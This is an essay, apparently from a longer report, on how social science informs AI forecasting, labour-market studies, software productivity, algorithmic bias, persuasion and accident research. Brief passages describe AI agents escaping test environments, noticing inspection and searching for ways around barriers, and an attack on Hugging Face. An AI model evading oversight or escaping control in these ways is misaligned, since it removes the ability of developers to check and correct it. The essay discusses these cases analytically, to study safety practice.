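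Other forecasters did better over the same period. Epoch AI found that median forecasts of AI's 2025 scores were roughly right on four benchmarks and too low on a fifth, which measured hacking skills. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also says that the combined forecast in a 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. These forecasters seem to have found AI's effects harder to judge than its capabilities, because revenue and public attention depend on customers and voters as well as on the technology.

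AI scientists could underestimate AI's test scores, as the experts did, and still be too hopeful about its use in hospitals, as Hinton was. A test score measures performance on fixed questions, whereas a hospital needs a system that works on every kind of scan and every unusual patient. The panellists' fields do not seem to explain their underestimates. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

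Another of the panel's forecasts can be checked at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. When the survey was taken, the figure was 1.5 hours.

### Why famous cases cannot give an error rate

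The radiologist and election cases count against AI scientists, and the Hugging Face case counts in their favor, but these cases don't show how often AI scientists are wrong. An error rate is the number of failed predictions divided by the number that could be checked, and famous cases include only some of the failures. Ten failures would be an error rate of 50% if AI scientists had made 20 checkable predictions about society, but only 1% if they had made 1,000.

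How a prediction turns out also affects whether people remember it. Hinton's forecast is famous because it clearly failed and because he is famous, while people rarely repeat a dull prediction that came true. Warnings about misbehaving agents became famous when agents misbehaved. A profession can therefore look foolish or wise depending on who picks the examples.

A fair count would choose predictions without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could collect every dated claim about jobs that AI scientists and economists made in, say, five major newspapers between 2013 and 2020. Judges who did not know the source of each claim could then decide whether it had come true. Researchers would need to record undated claims separately, because leaving them out would penalise people like Hinton who commit to a date. Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems because everyone answers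 the same questions and the organisers score every answer.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so even a good tournament record is a limited guide to who is right in the largest disputes.

Sceptics also have the advantage that most years bring little change, so they can often be right without insight. In that tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that nothing would change or a rule that current trends would continue, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving figures. Somebody who always predicts that a new technology will have little effect on elections or employment will be right in most years. But that record is a poor guide to the year in which the technology has a large effect, which is the year that matters most to a government.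 Simon, Altay and Mercier deserve more credit than somebody who always predicts little effect, because they explained why the effect would be small and their explanation fits what researchers later found. But one election year isn't enough to show how much of their success came from the explanation.

### Explaining an effect and forecasting it

Poor forecasts do not mean that social scientists know little about society. A researcher can measure the effect of one cause very precisely and still be unable to predict what will happen to a particular person or country. Suppose that an outcome *Y* depends on a cause *X* and on everything else, *ε*:

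$$Y=\beta X+\varepsilon$$

Suppose that β, the effect of *X*, is 1, that *X* has a standard deviation of 1 and *ε* a standard deviation of 4, and that *X* and *ε* are unrelated. With data on 10,000 people, a researcher could estimate β to within about 0.08. But *X* would account for only 1/17 of the variation in *Y*, or about 6%, which is similar to the weaker results in the Fragile Families Challenge, so the researcher would still have very little idea who will be evicted.

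Someone forecasting a whole society also has to predict causes, not only their effects, and guess whether relationships found in past data will hold under new conditions. Teams in the Grossmann tournaments had theories about how disease and isolation affect people's moods and prejudices, but they had never seen a pandemic combined with mass protests over race. Newer data helped teams that entered both tournaments predict the period from November 2020 to April 2021 more accurately in the autumn than they had in May.

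Explanations are also much easier to produce after the event. Anyone can now say that radiologists kept their jobs because of their other tasks, payment rules, insurers and the demand for scans. If hospitals had dismissed half their radiologists, economists could have explained that too, by pointing to high salaries, repetitive work and digital images. An explanation tests understanding only when someone commits to it beforehand and says how large each effect will be.

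Social scientists can often defend a narrower forecast. In 2016 an economist could have said that as long as insurers paid only for scans a doctor had read, hospitals would need doctors to read them. Predicting how many radiologists hospitals would employ in 2026 would also have required forecasts of the population's age, the price of a scan and the quality of the software.

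## What social research has found about AI in use

Social scientists have forecast change poorly, but much of their work measures effects that have already happened. By 2026 they had more than three years of records from workplaces that use AI. These records can show things that no test of a model can, such as whom a company has stopped hiring, but comparing the wrong groups can lead to false conclusions.

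### Young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, ask whether employers have cut back on workers whose tasks AI can do. They use payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for American companies. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a time. The comparison works like this:

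1. They score each occupation for its exposure to AI, using ratings of how far a language model could take over its tasks, and sort occupations into five groups from least to most exposed.
2. They divide workers by age. The youngest group is 22 to 25.
3. They set each group's employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 100 and track it from there.
4. They compare young workers in the two most exposed groups of occupations with young workers in the other three.

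By June 2026 employment had fallen by about 11% among young workers in the more exposed jobs and had risen by about 10% among those in the less exposed jobs. The first index therefore stood at 89 and the second at 110, and the shortfall is

$$1-\frac{89}{110}\approx 0.19$$

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the rest of their age group. The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025.

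The same records show no sign of mass unemployment. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers in exposed jobs did about as well as experienced workers elsewhere, and pay hardly changed. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. A coding benchmark might show that a model can do a junior programmer's work, but it could not show that the effect would fall on a 24-year-old applicant rather than a 45-year-old employee.

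Older workers' employment also helps test other explanations, since we would expect older programmers to have lost work too if demand for software had collapsed. But a general slowdown in hiring could still explain the pattern, because it hurts people who need a first job far more than people who already have one. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Young workers' employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the gap was still 17.8 points after the adjustment.

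Adjusting for education made much more difference. After they accounted for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree, the gap fell to 9.1 points. With interest rates, education and remote work all included, it was 8.0 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. There are two possible explanations, and the payroll data don't show which is right. Something else may have hurt young graduates after 2022 and been mistaken for an effect of AI. Or AI may be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

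The researchers also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its Claude models to do to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where AI mostly did the task, but was flat or rising where it mostly helped. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, so the result points towards AI as a cause.

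Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and do not estimate AI's causal effect. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Earlier versions of the study used estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring as the headline result. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say these estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

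### Danish firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

An occupation's exposure score measures what AI could do there, but not whether any employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured actual use by working with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of everyone's earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

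Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots (A) with the change at workplaces that didn't (N):

$$\text{effect}=(Y^{A}_{\text{after}}-Y^{A}_{\text{before}})-(Y^{N}_{\text{after}}-Y^{N}_{\text{before}})$$

The results on pay show why the "before" terms are necessary. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But the chatbot users had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the 9% gap doesn't measure the effect of chatbots on pay. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay, they found an effect close to zero. They could rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction, even though many users said that chatbots saved them time.

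As in the United States, early-career employment in Denmark had declined in several exposed occupations. But the share of early-career workers changed about as much at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at those that didn't. The estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even the largest decline compatible with the data would have lowered the overall early-career share by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, while the actual fall was about 0.6 points. By this reckoning, firms' adoption of chatbots explains less than a quarter of the decline and quite possibly none of it.

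Whether the Danish study refutes the American one depends on what each comparison leaves out. Suppose that early-career workers' share of jobs falls from 8% to 7.4% at adopting and non-adopting firms alike. The Danish method would then estimate that AI had no effect. That would be correct if a weak economy caused both falls, but not if managers at both kinds of firm stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. The American method would capture such a hiring freeze, but it would also capture any other trouble that hit exposed occupations.

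Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that cuts made in anticipation of AI would push their estimates towards zero, but they doubt that AI has affected non-adopters much. The exposed occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at 20%, and 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said that the technology had not changed their pay. This is good evidence about people with jobs, but the survey would not have reached graduates who had not found one.

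Timing may also explain some of the difference. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before coding agents that can edit whole projects came into wide use. The American records run 18 months longer, and the gap widened during that time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that firms choose whether to adopt AI, which can bias comparisons between adopters and non-adopters. If growing firms adopt AI first, their extra hiring could hide jobs that AI removed. The Danish team allowed for earlier trends at each workplace, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

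Research elsewhere has produced mixed findings on AI and employment. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026) reports that the economist Roberto Iacono examined Norway's complete records of employers and employees and found no solid evidence of displacement so far. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found reduced hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, reports that studies based on exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, and attributes this partly to different ways of calculating the scores.

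This dispute is mostly among economists, who largely agree on the facts but disagree about what would have happened to young workers without AI. Countries can help answer that question by keeping detailed employment records, but no benchmark can answer it.

### From more code to slightly more software

Workers in the Danish study reported saving time, but their pay and hours stayed the same. According to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the research, 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Another team has followed one kind of work from beginning to end to see what happens to the gains.

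Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They covered three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that edit files while the developer watches; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. They then compared each pair's output over the next 30 weeks.

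The table shows average output after adopting all the tools, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Stage of production | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the researchers' main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone, which can't release software. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%.

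The gains shrink because each stage needs something besides the output of the previous one. Somebody has to check that new code works, fit it into the project and decide whether it is ready for the public. Demirer and colleagues describe a single stage with the formula

$$G=\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here *A* is the factor by which material arriving from the previous stage increases, and *G* is the factor by which output increases. The weight θ measures how strongly output depends on the incoming material, and σ measures how easily that material can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is set to one half for illustration and people's effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises output by only 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by 26%. Better code-writing alone can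 hardly raise output any further, because output is now limited by how much people can check.

Even a released program has no effect until someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues checked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had increased in most of the four, sharply in some, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, and the researchers can't tell which from their data.

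Developers often adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from a paid GitHub subscription, and a 23% increase from Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines. Both effects are much smaller than that of AI agents, so the timing of adoption is unlikely to explain most of the increase. However, the study covers mainly public projects and leaves out the software that companies write for their own use.

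In a stricter test of cause and effect, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR randomly decided whether experienced developers could use AI on particular tasks. With the tools of early 2025, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They believed it had sped them up, which shows why a developer's own impression is weak evidence about productivity. The trial was small and its participants knew their projects very well, so it doesn't contradict the larger study outright.

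These numbers can change as AI improves. Among early adopters of Anthropic's Claude Code, the effect on commits rose after a stronger model came out in late 2025. A future system that reviewed code as reliably as a good engineer would remove one of the bottlenecks. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some of the bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that AI doesn't yet do well. Others depend on how a company organises its work, which a better model would not necessarily change.

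### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A system can also do exactly what its developers asked and still cause harm. The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors published in Science in 2019. The paper examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

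Some invented numbers illustrate the error. Suppose that white patients receive $2,000 of care a year for each chronic illness, and that Black patients, who often find it harder to get care, receive $1,400. The cost predictions are all correct, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient with five has a predicted cost of $7,000 and needs a sixth to qualify.

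Obermeyer and co-authors had both patients' health records and the algorithm's risk scores, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The team calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those the algorithm selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

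A standard test would have compared predicted costs with actual costs and found nothing seriously wrong. Finding the fault required someone to ask whether cost was a good measure of need for everyone, which depends on access to doctors, insurance and trust. The developers had checked for racial variables. Kroll and colleagues point out that they had also worried about bias and still missed the fault, because they didn't see what their choice of measure would do.

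The case also shows that social research can lead to a technical fix. If the problem is the outcome an algorithm predicts, engineers can train it to predict something closer to illness. They may then have to decide which illnesses count and how much, which is partly a decision about whom the programme is for.

### Persuasion turns out to be stronger than expected

In the studies of jobs and software, the measured effects were smaller than AI's abilities alone might suggest. Research on persuasion has given more cause for concern. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors, from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, released a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

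Researchers who examined only the models could have measured how fluent the models' arguments were, or asked another model to grade them, but they could not have learned whether listeners would donate money. Donations are a useful measure because people can tell a researcher that an argument was convincing without giving anything up. The comparison with skilled humans is also useful, because knowing what a good canvasser achieves helps us judge whether a given shift in opinion is alarming or trivial.

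These results are compatible with the finding that AI fakes had little measurable effect on the 2024 elections. People who join an experiment have agreed to pay attention, whereas most voters ignore most political messages. An effect on an election depends roughly on how many people talk to a persuasive system, how much each conversation changes their view, how long the change lasts and whether they would have voted anyway. The experiments raise estimates of how much each conversation changes people's views, but they don't settle the other three factors. However, millions of people now choose to talk to chatbots, which weakens the sceptics' argument that nobody will listen.

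### What accident researchers found inside organisations

An experiment can show how a person responds to a machine, but some failures build up over years among many people who each behave sensibly. Sociologists were studying such failures long before modern AI.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wanted to know why NASA had launched it when some engineers knew about problems with the seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced several years of decisions. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, and each time engineers and managers had studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made the next damage look more ordinary, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the people involved largely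 believed they were following the rules, which is more troubling than if reckless managers had broken them.

An AI developer could drift in the same way. If an agent escapes its test environment and does no harm, staff may investigate, fix the flaw and carry on. By the fifth escape, they may regard escapes as a routine nuisance. Vaughan's research implies that a company should decide before testing which events will stop the work, and should not treat a harmless outcome as proof of safety. OpenAI's failure to act on early signs before the attack on Hugging Face looks similar, although outsiders would need its internal messages to know whether staff had come to accept those signs or had overlooked them.

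Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He thought serious accidents were almost inevitable in systems with both complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. In such systems, an accident can happen without any single part failing badly, and an extra safety device may make matters worse by adding another part that can interact with the rest.

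Perrow's argument applies most directly to AI agents that act on many connected services within seconds. It suggests slowing them down, separating the services and leaving people time to respond. It also casts doubt on risk calculations that assume safeguards fail independently. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will both fail only once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but if one wrongly configured network disables both, the chance may be closer to one in 100. Kroll and colleagues say that organisations often mistakenly treat the risk of a system as the product of its parts' failure rates.

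They also warn that evidence from one setting may not apply in another, citing Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The version in the new airliner differed in important ways that the company didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, a model's good record as a writing assistant is weak evidence about what will happen when a hospital connects it to patients' prescriptions.

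Perrow's theory gives reasons for caution, but it doesn't predict which system will fail or when. After almost any disaster, someone can describe the system as complex and tightly coupled, yet many systems that fit this description have run for decades without a catastrophe. Vaughan's detailed history largely avoids this weakness.

### Whether AI agents are a new kind of machine

Some AI researchers object that these lessons come from machines without goals, such as rubber seals and valves. In tests, AI agents have recognized that they were being inspected and have searched for ways around barriers, which seals and valves can't do. A safeguard that has held a thousand times may therefore fail as soon as a more capable model searches for its weak point. An engineer who estimates failure rates from past experience would miss this risk.

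Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so alien that safety research has to start from scratch. They can point out that accident researchers have always dealt with systems that include people, who have goals of their own. Workers skip steps, disable alarms and learn what an inspector looks for. Much of safety science is about designing organisations that stay safe even when workers do these things.

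That reply is partly right, but human workers, unlike AI agents, share most of their colleagues' fears and can go to prison. A company can also run thousands of copies of one agent, all of which may have the same fault. Accident research is therefore more useful for deciding how an organisation should respond to a warning than for predicting what an agent will attempt. Developers have to find that out by experimenting on the agents.

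### Why AI researchers seldom study people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked why researchers on AI safety and ethics don't do more studies of people. They surveyed 93 researchers, mostly by contacting people who had attended a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17. The survey included 32 technical researchers, 26 in sociotechnical work, 25 in governance and 10 in normative fields such as philosophy.

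Researchers in all of these fields said they would value doing more research on people. They rated lack of time as the greatest barrier, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding (2.3), participants (1.8) and collaborators (1.7). One interviewee had to drop a planned $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000.

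Uncertainty about how to do such studies was also a barrier, though sociotechnical researchers reported less trouble with it than the others did. Some interviewees said existing experiments were badly designed, and one said companies update their models too often for slow studies to keep up. Others described pressure from supervisors. One doctoral student said an adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores, so the student was fitting social questions into what still looked like an ordinary AI thesis. A woman in a theoretical group feared that colleagues would take her less seriously if she studied people.

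Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often than the others. When Bo and colleagues described four risks and asked which methods would be useful, both technical and sociotechnical researchers favoured human studies, but the technical group's preference was 0.32 points weaker than the sociotechnical group's baseline of 0.74. Technical researchers faced the same main obstacles as everyone else, and no resource barrier differed significantly between fields.

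The interviewees were probably more open to other methods than the field as a whole. They attended a multidisciplinary conference, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that many had already worked with human research. Bo and colleagues do such research themselves and have an interest in its standing, but they also warn against "human-washing", their name for adding a few human participants to a study so that it looks valid.

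Explainable AI is an example of what can go wrong when a field waits too long to test its tools on people. Researchers spent years building tools that show why a model gave a particular answer, assuming that these would help people make better decisions. When others tested the tools on people, explanations sometimes made them rely too much on the model and make worse decisions, which could happen even when the engineering was sound.

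### Training, methods or mixed teams

These studies are valuable, but it is hard to say how much of their value came from training in social science. Vaughan's work is probably the best case for training. Engineers could also read NASA's records, and an official commission had already investigated. But Vaughan had a sociologist's habit of asking why a decision seemed reasonable to the people who made it, and she found an explanation that she would have missed by looking for a guilty manager.

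In the other studies, the method seems to have mattered more than the researchers' training in social science. Many computer scientists know how to subtract one change from another, and could have done so with the Danish records. METR, which is not an economics department, used a randomised trial to answer a question about people that no benchmark could answer. Training may still help researchers choose the right comparison, for example by making them suspect that workers who adopt chatbots were already better paid.

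A mixed team was important to the health study. Obermeyer is a physician, and one of his co-authors, Sendhil Mullainathan, is an economist. Between them they had reason to know how an illness appears in a patient's record and why spending can be a poor measure of it. The American employment study depended on people outside economics for its data. Its exposure scores came from Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, and its data on how people use AI came from Anthropic. Without knowledge of what the models could do, the economists would not have known which occupations to compare.

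Access to data was at least as important as any of these. Demirer's team combined public records with internal data from Microsoft, Brynjolfsson's team needed payroll data from ADP, and Humlum and Vestergaard needed a state that can link survey answers to pay records. An AI company that hired sociologists but kept its usage records from them would gain little. Outside researchers may have the training and the method, but they depend on companies for the data, and a company can decline to share records that would make its product look harmful.

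## Social science in climate, nuclear and pandemic advice

Technical experts advised governments on radioactive fallout, climate change and Covid-19, which all had large social effects. Researchers can now compare much of that advice with what happened. AI is harder to study than these older dangers because companies can withhold the records that outside researchers need, and many of its predicted effects haven't happened yet.

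### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, heavy rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident on British hill farms. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) describes the government's response. On 13 May officials found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in lamb from Cumbria, in north-west England, above the government's limit of 1,000 for meat. In June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. The restrictions covered more than 4 million sheep on about 9,000 farms, and the last ended only in 2012.

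The government expected a short ban because lambs excrete caesium quickly. The concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days, so a lamb that starts at *C₀* and takes in no more caesium will have, after *t* days,

$$C(t)=C_0\,2^{-t/12}$$

By this formula, a lamb at 1,500 falls below the limit in about a week and reaches roughly 450 after three weeks. But the formula works only if the lamb stops eating caesium. Government scientists believed it would, because they expected caesium to become fixed in the soil and stay out of new grass. They based that belief on research on lowland clay soils. Hill soils are mostly acidic and peaty, and caesium stays mobile in them, so the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating it. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite.

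Advisers also assumed that farmers could wait to sell their lambs. Hill farmers have very little good pasture. They normally bring lambs down to it for about three weeks of fattening, then sell them for slaughter, which brings in their only significant income of the year. A farmer who held lambs back ran short of grass for the breeding ewes, while the lambs lost condition and value. Choosing the right day to sell takes skill, because it depends on prices, disease, the state of the pasture and how badly the farmer needs cash. The monitoring scheme that replaced the complete ban required at least five days' notice of a sale, which made it much harder for farmers to act on that judgement.

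The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers in the late 1980s. They found that the experts had failed to recognise how much the farmers knew about sheep, the local land and running a hill farm. Official certainty also made the farmers suspicious, because they were used to adapting to things they couldn't predict. *The science of the lambs* (Collins and Pinch, 2014) quotes a farmers' union representative who was more hopeful when scientists admitted ignorance: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" Many of the farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a fire in 1957 had released radioactivity. Nobody had measured contamination in the nearby hills before Chernobyl, so the farmers reasonably wondered whether some of it was older. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) argues that people's trust in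 scientific advice depends on the social relationships and identities they feel it affects.

The scientists made two different kinds of mistake. The farmers understood pasture and markets, and could have told officials at once that holding lambs back was impractical. But there is little sign that they knew how caesium behaves in peat. A soil chemist who had worked in the hills might have caught the mistake about peat without a sociologist's help. Even specialists took years to understand the problem. According to edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected*, scientists later found that the time contamination took to halve in plants, water and young fish had lengthened from between one and four years to between six and 30. The government did learn to consider soil type. In February 1988, it dismissed a landowners' claim about caesium because the claim relied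 on a study of silty soil in the United States (Hansard 1988).

Wynne studied the failure afterwards and had no part in the original advice. An adviser with experience of hill farming, or an anthropologist who had spent a season in the area, could probably have prevented the mistake about pasture. Wynne's interviews explained why farmers stopped believing the government even when its later statements were sound.

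Farmers and scientists eventually worked together, with mixed results. Farmers helped with the monitoring and discussed the readings, and came to trust local scientists who admitted uncertainty. In 1997 a project team that included Nisbet asked farmers, conservation bodies and others about alternatives to the restrictions, such as clean feed or capsules that reduce how much caesium a sheep absorbs. Those consulted rejected many of the alternatives as harmful to the land, poor value or bad for the reputation of hill lamb, and the restrictions stayed in place.

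The restrictions ended because experts changed how they measured the risk. Officials had applied the 1986 limit for decades. The Food Standards Agency then estimated that people who ate a lot of the lamb received a radiation dose of at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. Nisbet, whose present employer published the guidance behind this change, also credits the years of discussion with farmers. Those discussions improved trust and ruled out impractical remedies, but earlier attention to dose might have ended the restrictions sooner.

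### Research money and the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Its authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting net emissions). The second and third subjects depend heavily on how people behave, so social science is clearly relevant to them. Critics often complain that natural scientists still dominate the panel, and that economists dominate its social science. Research funding and citations offer a partial test of this complaint, although they don't show how many of the panel's authors come from each field.

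Overland and Sovacool (2020), in *The misallocation of climate research funding*, searched a database of 4.3 million research grants, worth $1.3 trillion, for climate-related terms. They averaged the results from a short list of nine terms and a long list of 89. They estimate that between 1990 and 2018, climate research in the natural and technical sciences received $40 billion, nearly nine times the $4.6 billion that went to climate research in the social sciences and humanities.

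Overland and Sovacool then checked a random sample of 1,500 social science grants to see how many were about mitigation. They concluded that this work had received $393 million, or 0.12% of all research funding. These figures are inconsistent, because 0.12% of $1.3 trillion is about $1.6 billion. Both amounts are tiny compared with $40 billion, so the error hardly affects the argument, but the 0.12% is not reliable enough to quote as a precise result. The database also covers only competitive grants, so it leaves out much of the money that universities in countries such as France and Germany receive directly.

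Low funding doesn't necessarily mean that the panel ignores social science. Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu (2022), in *Science for whom?*, report that Max Callaghan and co-authors examined more than 400,000 climate publications and found the social sciences over-represented in the IPCC's recent reports, and agriculture and engineering under-represented. Sovacool helped write both this paper and the one on funding, and their findings are compatible. If funders pay for few social studies of climate change, the panel can cite a large share of them and still have little to say about how to change people's behaviour.

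The evidence on economics is also indirect. Sovacool and colleagues surveyed the leaders of 1,000 publicly funded projects on climate and energy, and economics was among the disciplines that benefited most, along with communication studies, computer science and chemical engineering. But they cite a review of the top 300 economics journals, in which 71% devoted less than 1% of their articles to climate change between 2000 and 2019. If economists dominate the panel's social science, they come from a small part of their profession.

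One of the most influential economic studies of climate change came from outside the panel. The British government commissioned the *Stern Review*, published in 2006, to estimate the economic effects of climate change, and the United Nations later drew on it. Economists disagreed sharply about its discount rate, which determines how much future harm counts today. Harm worth *D* in *t* years has a present value of

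$$PV=\frac{D}{(1+r)^t}$$

At a discount rate of 1.4%, close to the one in the *Stern Review*, $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about $250,000 today. At 4% it counts as about $20,000. The disagreement over the rate was partly about facts, such as how fast the economy will grow, and partly about how much people now owe to people not yet born. Ministers who commissioned an economist got a number they could use, but it depended partly on an ethical judgement that economists have no special authority to make.

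Overland and Sovacool think the shortage of social research left unanswered the most urgent question, which is how to get people and governments to act. They found hardly any social research on climate change from before 1990. In their view, funders have assumed that politicians and citizens would change course once natural scientists explained the problem and its technical remedies. Even some of the social research followed natural scientists' priorities, with much of it focused on the Arctic, where ice is melting but few of the world's emissions come from.

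This is a plausible account of something people recognised late, but the evidence that low funding caused the delay is weak. Overland and Sovacool acknowledge that their data can't explain why funders divided the money as they did. They also note that social scientists had already proposed carbon taxes and climate clubs (groups of countries that agree to cut emissions together). Governments that didn't adopt these ideas may have lacked votes more than research. More studies might have shown how to win those votes, or might have had no effect on an oil-producing country's policy. Overland and Sovacool are social scientists and declare an interest in more funding for their field, though they also criticise the field, citing a review of 4,444 energy studies in which 29% had no research design.

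### Britain's advice on Covid-19

Psychologists had a place in Britain's Covid-19 advice from the start. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings experts together to advise ministers during a crisis. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the public inquiry she chairs, lists behavioural science among the group's main disciplines, along with medicine, epidemiology and virology. James Rubin, a psychologist, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had been "clearly not a full member" of an advisory committee whose meetings he attended in 2009 and 2010. In 2020 SAGE invited him to its first meeting on the new virus, and in February he began chairing SPI-B, a group of behavioural and social scientists that advised SAGE.

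But the behavioural scientists had little contact with the people who modelled the epidemic. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, described the links between the two groups as "non-existent initially". Models typically assumed that people's behaviour would stay the same unless the government intervened, but it changed a great deal, often unpredictably.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. The average number of people whom each infected person infects is roughly

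$$R=c\,p\,d$$

where *c* is the number of contacts a day, *p* the chance of infection at each contact and *d* the number of days for which a person is infectious. Suppose that *c* is 10, *p* is 0.05 and *d* is 5, so that *R* is 2.5. After five rounds of infection, one case leads to about 98 new cases in the latest round. If frightened people cut their contacts by 40% before any lockdown, *R* falls to 1.5 and the figure is about eight. A model that keeps *c* fixed would predict far too many cases, and might later credit a lockdown with a change that people had already made for themselves.

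Better links with SPI-B might not have solved this. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that few models include predictions of such changes because researchers lack a good quantitative understanding of them. A psychologist might have warned him that people would reduce their contacts but been unable to say whether by 10% or 40%. Social scientists did poorly in forecasting tournaments during the same pandemic, which suggests that they would have struggled to estimate the size of the reduction.

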